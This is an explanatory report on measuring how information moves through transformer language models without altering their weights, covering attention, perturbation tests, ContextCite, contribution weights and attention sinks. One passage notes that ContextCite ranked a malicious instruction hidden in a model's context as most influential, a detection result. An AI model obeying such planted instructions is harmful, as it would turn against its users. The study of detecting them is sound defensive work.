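# Measuring internal propagation and attention accessibility in language models without changing their weights

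## What does it mean to measure a language model without changing its weights?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers learned during training that normally stay fixed afterward. Researchers can retrain a model and observe what changes, or leave the weights alone and measure what happens as the model processes text. Measurements with fixed weights describe the model people actually use rather than an altered copy.

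This report covers measurements of propagation and attention accessibility. Propagation is the movement of information from an input word through the network to the output. Attention accessibility is roughly how much the model can use information from an earlier point in the text when it processes a later one. The term has no settled technical definition and can mean at least three different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

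### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most are decoder-only, which means they read text from left to right and predict what follows. Given the prompt "Ana put the red key in the drawer. The key is in the", a competent model continues with "drawer".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has 14, counting one token per word and one for the full stop. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model then keeps one vector at each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs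 of all earlier layers. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each block of the network has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At the final "the", a head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector at that position by a weight matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position by two other matrices to get a key and a value.
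2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length. This gives one score per position.
3. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The final "the" has no later positions, but "red" can draw only on "Ana", "put", "the" and itself.
4. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are shares that sum to one.
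5. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these shares, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the final "the".

The feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention can move information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot use any word before the current one.

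After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This whole pass, which processes the 14 prompt tokens together, is called prefill. The model then generates text one token at a time. It appends "drawer", computes a query for it, and compares that query with keys it stored during prefill.

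### Visible, attended to, usable

A token is visible to a later position if the attention mask lets that position read it. It is attended to if it receives attention weight. It is usable if it can change the answer.

These senses differ because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what it copies. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

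A small invented example shows how. Suppose a model has a single head, which at the final "the" gives weight 0.6 to the full stop and 0.4 to "drawer". The value vector of the full stop is zero, and that of "drawer" is 2 in the one dimension that matters for the answer. The head's output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Now replace the full stop with a semicolon that has the same key and also a value of zero. The output is still 0.8 and the answer is still "drawer". The full stop was visible and took most of the attention, but its identity had no effect. (Tokens that regularly absorb attention this way are known as attention sinks.)

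The result depends somewhat on whether the experimenter replaces the full stop or hides it. Hiding it shifts its share to "drawer" and raises the output from 0.8 to 2, because a token with no content of its own can still dilute the others.

Usability also depends on the question. Swapping "red" for "blue" should not affect the model's answer about where the key is, but it would matter if the prompt ended "The color of the key is". A token can also be usable without receiving any direct attention from the final position. An early layer may copy information about "drawer" into the residual stream at the full stop, and in a later layer the final position may get that information by attending to the full stop.

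### Four kinds of access

The methods for studying propagation differ in what they require and in what they disturb.

| Access | What the experimenter does | What it requires | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Varies the input and compares outputs, including output probabilities where available | An ordinary interface to the model | Only the input |
| Read-only | Records attention weights, hidden states or gradients | The weights, or a server that exposes internal values | Nothing in the model |
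| Run-time intervention | Alters activations or attention during a run | The ability to write to internal values | The run, but not the weights |
| Retraining | Updates the weights | Training code, data and computing power | The model itself |

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes during a run, and hidden states are the activations in the residual stream. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to these values. Computing gradients takes a backward pass, but the weights change only if someone then applies an update.

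In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, by setting three neurons in one feed-forward layer to 10. The model then completed "The truth is the" with "lie", though its weights had not changed.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states, for instance to predict whether an answer will be correct. Training changes only the probe's weights. The language model runs exactly as it would without the probe, so the measurement is read-only. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) classify a hallucination probe as a "read" for this reason in *OrigaMI*, a system for running such tools on live models. They also checked that their system, when it does not steer the model, produces the same output token for token as the unmodified software. A read-only test can still be part of an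 intervention. One method they implemented tests a hidden state at layer 12 and, if the test is positive, adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 that pushes the model toward refusal.

Papers on AI audits use similar terms but draw the boundaries differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors can only query a system and observe its outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level between them, which includes output log-probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on custom data, which changes the weights. These levels describe how much access a company gives, and one level can cover both reading a model's activations and retraining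 it.

### Jacobians, probes and two ways to score them

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of one vector on each entry of another. Suppose a function turns (a, b) into (2a + b, ab). At a = 1 and b = 3, the output is (5, 3) and the Jacobian has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 1). The first column, (2, 3), means that raising a by 0.01 raises the outputs by 0.02 and 0.03. In a transformer, the first vector might be the hidden state at "drawer" in an early layer and the second the hidden state at the final "the" many layers later. Predictions made this way are reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually not a small change.

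A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum. If a hidden state is (0.5, −1.0) and the probe has weights (2, 1) and a constant of 0.3, its score is 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.3. A logistic function converts this score to a probability of about 57%. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and training and checking probes on them is a separate topic.

The Spearman correlation measures how closely two measurements agree in how they rank tokens, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Suppose attention weight ranks five tokens as full stop, "drawer", "key", "in", "red", while the effect of replacing each token ranks them "drawer", "key", "in", "red", full stop. The correlation is 0, but it would be 1 without the full stop, because the other four tokens are in the same order on both lists. With so few tokens, a single attention sink, here the full stop, can hide perfect agreement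 among the rest.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a warning score is 0.9 and 0.4 for two runs that failed, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for three that succeeded. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so if one run in a thousand fails, a score with an AUROC of 0.95 can still produce mostly false alarms.

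### Recording what happens inside

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this work, places named hook points throughout a model. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook function leaves the activation unchanged unless it returns a new set of numbers to replace it. A single line of code can therefore turn a read-only measurement into an intervention. Some hooks stay in place until the user removes them, so an intervention left over from one experiment can contaminate the next recording.

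Older versions of TransformerLens rebuilt each supported model inside the library and, by default, rearranged its weights to make them easier to analyze. This should not affect predictions, but the hidden states can differ from those of the released model. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that wraps the original model, keeps its raw weights, and supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

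NNsight, the tool behind the "lie" example, lets researchers write an experiment on their own computer and send it to NDIF, a shared service that hosts large open-weight models. This helps because a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied fairly weak models, which scored below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

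Attention weights are harder to record than hidden states because fast software never stores them. A prompt of N tokens produces an N-by-N table of weights for every head. For 16,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 260 billion numbers, or over 500 gigabytes at two bytes each. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids writing the table to the GPU's main memory by processing the keys and values in small blocks. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum for the softmax, rescales the partial result as each block arrives, and discards the scores. The output is exact, and the memory needed grows in proportion to N instead of N². In a test on GPT-2 medium, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Methods of this type are now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for serving models.

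A researcher who wants the attention weights can switch to the basic implementation, which stores the full table of them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation describes the available implementations as performing the same computation, so the switch only reduces speed and increases memory use. Another option is to save a layer's inputs with a hook and recompute only the part of the table that matters. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does this for one head in one layer of models that control robots, and reports negligible overhead.

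Blum and colleagues instead modified the fast method so that it exports every attention weight above a chosen threshold. Because the weights in a row sum to one, at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the prompt is. On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token inputs, this slowed generation by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. In a test that altered a single layer, two general research tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, increased the time per token by 154% and 443% respectively. Delays that long are tolerable in a laboratory, but probably not in a service that has to check every request.

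### What commercial interfaces expose

All of these tools require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally do not have. Even output probabilities are becoming harder to get. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a work on watermarking, lists several commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities, commonly for no more than the 20 most likely tokens. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as "always empty". On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return log-probabilities, although the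 older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Companies have reasons to limit outside access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can infer details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, and that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for example with interfaces that permit some internal measurements while the weights stay on the company's servers. For now, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to a black-box interface.

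A tester without access to log-probabilities has to estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times. If a model gives a certain answer half the time, 100 runs will typically put the estimate within 10 percentage points of the true value. That is too imprecise to detect an input change that shifts the probability by two or three points.

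## What can inputs and outputs alone reveal?

A user who can only send text to a model and read its answers can still find out which parts of the text affect those answers. The basic experiment is to change one token, run the model again and compare the answers. Comparing output probabilities works much better.

### Replacing or deleting one token

With the prompt "Ana put the red key in the drawer. The key is in the", the experiment goes like this:

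1. Run the prompt and record the probability of the answer "drawer".
2. Change one token and leave the others as they are.
3. Run the new prompt and record the probability of "drawer" again, even if the model now prefers another word.
4. Take the drop in probability as the token's score, restore the token and go on to the next.

With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| Change | Probability of "drawer" | Drop |
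|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| "Ana" becomes "Tom" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "red" becomes "blue" | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Second "key" becomes "lamp" | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| First "drawer" becomes "box" | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| First "drawer" deleted | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Researchers often compare log-probabilities rather than raw probabilities, because a fall from 0.02 to 0.0002 is a hundredfold change but looks negligible as a difference. They call the test leave-one-out when it deletes a token. Replacing a token tests whether the answer changes to match the new text, while deleting it tests whether the model can still produce the answer without it.

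Leave-one-out takes one run per token plus one for the original prompt, which is 15 runs here and 16,001 for a prompt of 16,000 tokens. Most studies therefore score whole sentences. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, studied classifiers built from language models and merged neighboring sentences in long documents until at most 64 units remained. Leave-one-out still took 33 to 36 times as long as their method, which uses attention weights from a single run. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster but less accurate approximations, such as using a smaller model to decide which sentences are worth scoring.

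According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), API-only services typically don't provide the full interface needed to score a specified answer. Estimating each probability from 100 samples instead would increase the number of runs from 15 to 1,500.

### The result depends on the replacement

Deleting "drawer" leaves "in the. The key is in the", which is ungrammatical, so a lower score for the answer may reflect the missing information, the broken grammar or both. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of six kinds of input change on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts a text badly, was 3.9 for the original texts. At a 30% replacement rate, it rose to 5.4 with synonyms and to 8.6 with random tokens. Replacements chosen to do as much damage as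 possible had a larger effect than random ones at the same positions.

Even sensible replacements can give different results. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated how often a model that cites a retrieved passage has really answered from memory. They changed a date throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted answers with the new date as coming from the passages and answers with the old date as coming from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, the share from memory was 4.6% when they moved the date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Presumably the model is more likely to reject a date that looks absurd. There is no neutral size of change that would give the true rate.

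Abbas and colleagues also found a mistake in their first version. They had edited the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could go on to give the year as 2029. A model that took the right year from the title counted as answering from memory, and this roughly doubled the measured rates. The larger Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the edits, giving both dates and objecting to the source in about a quarter of cases.

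Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all possible tokens instead of choosing one replacement. They weight each token by how likely the model considers it in that position, given the rest of the prompt. Because language models only predict forward, they compute this weight with Bayes' rule. They multiply the token's probability after the preceding text by the probability of the remaining prompt after that token, then scale the weights to sum to one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's original probability to its weighted average probability.

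Suppose the model gives "drawer" a weight of 0.4 in its first position, "box" 0.4 and "bag" 0.2. The answer "drawer" has a probability of 0.80 with "drawer" in that position and 0.03 with either of the other words. The average is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.338, and the score is ln(0.80 / 0.338), or about 0.86. For "red", the average stays close to 0.80, so the score is about zero. A negative score means likely alternatives would have made the response more probable. In one prompt, part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a more coherent response when Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence".

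The method has no settings to choose, but it takes many model runs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scoring the 14-token prompt exactly would take about 700,000. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The method also needs probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, which are easy to get from a model running locally but not from most commercial services.

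### When the text says something twice

Suppose Ana's prompt mentioned the drawer in two sentences. Deleting either mention alone would barely change the answer, so leave-one-out would score both near zero, even though the answer depends on at least one of them being present.

Long documents often state the same fact in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects questions about reports, filings and other long documents with charts and tables. In about a fifth of the test questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere the benchmark had not marked. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid either the marked location or every copy they had found. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 86% correctly with the marked location hidden, but only 31% with all the found copies hidden. Across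 four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden but became wrong when all the found copies were hidden. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model.

Hiding every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the input, but it doesn't identify which copy the model used. If locations A and B both state the fact, a model that normally reads A gives the same answers as one that normally reads B, whether A, B or both are hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol still got 53% right with all known copies hidden, perhaps by using memory or other clues, or by guessing.

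Cheng and colleagues found a similar weakness when they checked leave-one-out against passages that people had marked as evidence. On questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the answer's probability by at least five percentage points, leave-one-out did almost as well as their own method on their main model. On the remaining questions it was 20 to 30 points behind. Not all of these misses are errors, though. On some questions the model didn't need the document, so a score of zero for every passage correctly describes the model, even if it is useless to someone looking for evidence.

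### Adding context from the end backward

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) introduced context-length probing, which varies how much of the preceding text the model gets. The model first gets only the last token before the prediction, then the last two, then the last three, and so on. The method compares each prediction with the one from the longest context using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability with the longest context and q is its probability with the shorter one. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. A context token's score is how much the divergence falls when that token is added.

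The key example is simpler if every word other than "drawer" counts as a single alternative. The full prompt gives "drawer" a probability of 0.80. If "The key is in the" alone gives it 0.05, and adding the full stop changes nothing, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.95), or about 1.91. If adding the earlier "drawer" then raises the probability to 0.60, the divergence falls to 0.09, and that earlier token gets a score of about 1.8. All the tokens before it share the remaining 0.09.

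The scores depend on the order in which tokens are added to the context. If the text mentions the drawer twice, the later mention is added first and gets most of the credit, while leave-one-out would credit neither. Cífka and Liutkus therefore warn against interpreting a high score as the importance of a token in isolation, since the score measures what the token adds to the text that follows it.

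One run gives a prediction at every position, each with a different amount of context, so N runs over overlapping segments can score every prediction in a document of N tokens. Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two GPT-2 models and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on eight documents totaling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in predictions came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens, but predictions of proper names kept improving with more distant text. These models accept at most 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about current models with far longer contexts.

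Texts with the start cut off were fairly natural inputs for the tested models, because their training texts also began at arbitrary points. Cífka and Liutkus note that models with differently prepared training data may need further training before the method works properly, which would change their weights.

### Learning from many random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences in a context by deleting many at once. It makes random versions of the context, in which each sentence is equally likely to be kept or dropped, and records the probability p that the model would give its original response to each version. It converts p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, and each sentence's weight is its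 score.

The fit uses LASSO, a type of regression that pushes most weights to zero. This works because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 random versions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would need 98 deletions.

Random deletions also help with repeated facts, because some versions lack both copies. Suppose two sentences state where the key is, and the logit is 3 if at least one is present and −3 if both are missing. The logit is always 3 when the first sentence is present and averages 0 when it is missing, because the second sentence is still there half of the time. The first sentence therefore gets a weight of 3, and so does the second (ignoring the LASSO penalty). Leave-one-out would give both zero. The sum is still an approximation, since it predicts −1.5 when both are missing instead of −3. Yuan and colleagues likewise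 found that a method of this type split the credit among copies.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on question answering and news summaries. With 32 versions, it matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods at predicting how deletions affect the response. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the context as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. In the later comparison by Cheng and colleagues, ContextCite used 128 versions. Its top-ranked passage matched one that people had marked as evidence on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 80% for leave-one-out.

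ContextCite was much worse at distinguishing answers that came from the context from those that came from memory. In the date experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.51, which is no better than guessing. They argue that deletion removes support for every possible answer, whereas changing the date forces the model to choose between two. If the model has memorized the date, it can give the same answer without the passage, whether or not it used the passage the first time. The test somewhat favors replacement, which also supplied the labels, and only 35 answers counted as coming from memory.

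The best signals in the same comparison contrasted the model's predictions at the date with and without the retrieved passages. They reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but mostly reflected whether the model could produce the date without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so in 220 cases, and in 191 of them it still followed the edited passages.

### Estimating hidden states from output statistics

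Another approach is to leave the input unchanged and look for traces of the hidden states in the output probabilities. The 2026 post *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* describes an experiment with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The experiment ran 100 short texts (1,539 tokens) through the model and calculated three numbers for each output: the entropy of the probabilities (how uncertain the model was), and the skewness and variance of the distribution (its shape and spread). A linear regression then used these numbers to predict the first principal component of the hidden states, the direction along which they vary most.

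The highest Spearman correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.65. The post's table lists 0.65 for layer 11 and 0.64 for layer 12, although the post attributes the higher figure to the final hidden layer. Earlier layers were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.36 at layer 3.

A correlation of 0.65 means the two rankings agree moderately well. The post squares it to conclude that about 40% of the variance is recoverable, but a squared rank correlation doesn't measure variance explained. Even a perfect correlation would recover only one number per token, while a hidden state in this model has 768. We should also expect some agreement in the last layers, because the model computes its output directly from the final hidden state.

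The experiment also doesn't make the method usable on a closed model. The regression had to learn from real hidden states, and its features describe the full output distribution, which commercial interfaces generally don't return. The author had not yet tried another model, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text. The result is a modest statistical link in one small model, and it doesn't show which input token influenced the output.

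### The right cell, but not the route

Changing the input works best when the possible changes are few and clean. Two companion posts from June 2026, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* and *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describe a small transformer that receives a string of bits, called the memory, followed by an address. The model has to output the bit at that address. If the memory is 0110 and the address is 10 (binary for 2), the answer is 1, the bit in cell 2 counting from zero.

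The task takes at least two layers, because the final position has to collect the address before it can find the cell. With a small memory, the attention weights showed one layer gathering the address and the next attending to the right cell. With a larger memory, two layers were no longer enough. Widening the network or training it longer didn't help, but adding a third layer did.

The author then flipped individual memory bits in the deeper model's input. Flipping the bit at the address changed the output to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output about 0.5% of the time. The model was therefore almost always using the correct cell, but its attention maps no longer showed this. For most addresses, attention from the final position was hardly concentrated on that cell.

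The flip test gives clear results because its inputs have three properties that ordinary prompts lack: each bit has exactly one alternative, every altered input is as normal as the original, and no other cell holds a copy of the answer.

Even here, the test didn't show how the bit reached the output. The data contradicted the author's first guess, that one layer refined a lookup begun by earlier layers, and the second, that different heads handled different addresses. To find the route, the author had to intervene at run time by copying parts of the residual stream from one run into another. This showed the bit's value moving across the layers from its cell toward the final position.

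Inputs and outputs can establish that a word in the prompt mattered, but not which route its information took through the model. Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every possible prompt, but the final position gets information about "drawer" directly from that word in one model and through the full stop in the other. Replacing words, deleting them or shortening the context would give the same results in both models, so these tests couldn't distinguish the two routes.

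## Does an attention weight show how much information moved?

A head can give a token most of its attention and copy nothing from it, as in the earlier example of the full stop. A researcher who can read a model's internals therefore can't rely on attention weights alone to find the route information took.

### One weight, three factors

Within one attention layer, a head's output at position i is a weighted sum:

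oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and vⱼ is the value vector at j after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Suppose a head reads from two tokens, and the vectors have only two dimensions:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value vector | (−0.1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Weight × value | (−0.08, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) |

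The output is the sum of the last row, (0.32, 0.2). Token A gets four times as much attention as B, but the output comes almost entirely from B. A's part actually shortens the output, which would be (0.4, 0.2) without it.

A token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the length of its value vector, and the direction of that vector compared with the output. Researchers have proposed measures that use one, two or all three of these.

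| Measure | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight × length of value | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Contribution weight | −0.18 | 1.18 |

### Adding length

The second measure, from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), is the attention weight multiplied by the length, or norm, of the value vector. B's value vector has a norm of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and multiplying by the weight of 0.2 gives 0.45. The same calculation for A gives 0.08.

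Kobayashi and colleagues used this measure to explain an earlier finding about BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Its heads give a lot of attention to a special token that separates two passages, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. In 992 sequences from Wikipedia, the separator's weighted value vectors were generally short. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its value vector tended to be, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

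BERT also reduced the influence of common words in this way. The more frequent a word was, the shorter its value vectors tended to be (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length). Attention weights alone would not show this, because they had almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

### Adding direction

Length doesn't show whether two value vectors reinforce each other or cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of the output each token accounts for along the output's own direction:

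cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · αᵢⱼvⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖²

For the two tokens, the calculation goes like this:

1. The squared length of the output is 0.32² + 0.2² = 0.1424.
2. For A, the dot product is 0.32 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.0256. Dividing by 0.1424 gives −0.18.
3. For B, it is 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.168, which gives 1.18.

Contribution weights always sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative. A negative weight means that the token's contribution has a component opposite to the output's direction.

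The formula is the same as multiplying the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For A that is 0.8 × 0.265 × (−0.848), and for B it is 0.2 × 5.93 × 0.995. In a layer with several heads, the measure uses their combined output, so it also reflects how much each head adds. Attention weights don't show this, because they sum to one even in a head that adds almost nothing.

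The measure also has weaknesses. If two equally weighted tokens have values of 1 and −0.9 in a single dimension, the output is only 0.05 and the contribution weights are 10 and −9, which are correct but hard to read as shares. A token with zero contribution can also still matter. If the output is (1, 0) and one token supplied (0, 1), that token's contribution is zero, but removing it would change the output to (1, −1), which points 45 degrees away from the original.

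In Llama-3.1-8B, for tokens after the first, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Attention weight and length together explained 58%, and attention weight and direction together explained 83%. All three factors together determine the contribution weight by definition, so these figures show which factors vary most, not whether the measure identifies the tokens a model needs.

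### Removal tests on four models

To test that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored every token in each head of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B by the average size of its contribution to later positions. They set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in one test, and those of the lowest-scoring tokens in another. They compared the results with rankings by raw attention, by weight times length, and by weight times length divided by the length of the layer's output. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. With a good ranking, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and little in the second.

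On math word problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Taking length into account helped, and adding direction helped most. The results on educational web text were similar, though DeepSeek-7B was a partial exception when the researchers removed the highest-scoring tokens. On question-answering and other tasks, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when the researchers used contribution weights to choose what to remove.

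However, these tests protected attention sinks from removal. When the researchers lifted that protection, raw attention ranked the sinks highest, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, so the damage grew more gradually. The test treats more damage as evidence of a better ranking, so raw attention would have scored higher. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat this as a distortion because they want to know which tokens carry meaning. That is reasonable, but it means contribution weights don't reliably identify every position a model needs. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, deteriorated early when the researchers removed its lowest-scoring tokens, because most of the measures had rated some of the sinks as unimportant.

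Setting a value vector to zero also favors measures that include the value vector, because it removes exactly the quantity they measure. Deleting a word from the prompt, by contrast, changes the keys, queries and values at later positions too.

### Do attention sinks store or suppress?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71% of the attention on average, across all layers and heads, but makes only 14% of the contribution. In the 1B model it gets 63% and contributes 24%. There, weight times length would put it at 15%, so including direction made the first token look more important, not less. (The paper lists identical figures for the 3B and 8B models, which may be a copying error.)

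In the older explanation, a sink is a passive store for attention that a head has no use for. As *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with no good match must still put its attention somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later position can read them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, but the value is so short that the head adds very little.

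An attention head can be useful even when it does very little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks keep a model from mixing the information at different positions too much.

Models perform worse without their attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that when models otherwise kept only recent text, keeping the first four tokens as sinks was enough to restore performance, but keeping one or two was not. This doesn't show that sinks pass on information, because removing a sink moves its share of attention to other tokens, and that alone could lower performance.

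Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran a more specific test on Llama-3.1-8B. They left the attention weights unchanged and shrank only the first token's value vector, in layers 2 to 30, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, though it should have changed little if the sink were merely a store. They also found that the first token's value vector points somewhat away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other.

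Researchers have concluded that attention sinks actively suppress information. A head often gives tiny weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up because their values share a direction. For example, 100 such tokens, each with a weight of 0.002 and a value of 1 in that direction, add 0.2 in total. If the sink has the remaining weight of 0.8 and a value of −0.25 in the same direction, it adds −0.2 and cancels their contribution.

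This leads to a prediction that the older account doesn't make. If a sink simply diluted the other tokens, the head's output should be smallest when the sink takes all the attention. In the example, an output of zero occurs at a weight of 0.8. At a weight of 1 the output is −0.25, so the head is adding something again. For real vectors, the length of the output is approximately

‖o‖ ≈ √(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

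where α is the sink's weight, s is the length of its value vector, κ is the typical length of the other values and γ is their typical dot product with the sink. The example has s = 0.25, κ = 1 and γ = −0.25. A negative γ always puts the minimum below α = 1, and the measured outputs in Llama-3.1-8B followed this pattern.

The perplexity test shows that the sink's value matters, but not that its direction is the reason. The model may have learned to rely on a constant vector. A stronger test would rotate the value vector while keeping its length the same. Some separate evidence does support suppression. When the sink's value was set to zero, the weakest head outputs all moved into the narrow range of directions that ordinary tokens share.

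*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast the same information to many positions. The two kinds look alike in attention maps but differ in their value vectors. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while those of another group, mostly in deeper layers, were of normal length. Setting the first group's values to zero had little effect on the final representations, as the passive account predicts, while removing the second group's contribution had a clear effect. These results come from image models, where every position can attend to every other, and may not carry over to language models. But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction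 for language models, where only sinks with large value vectors strongly influence the hidden states.

When the first position in a prompt is an attention sink, replacing the word there may have no effect on the answer, while zeroing the value vector at that position may do a lot of harm. In that case, the model needs the vector even though it doesn't need any information from the word.

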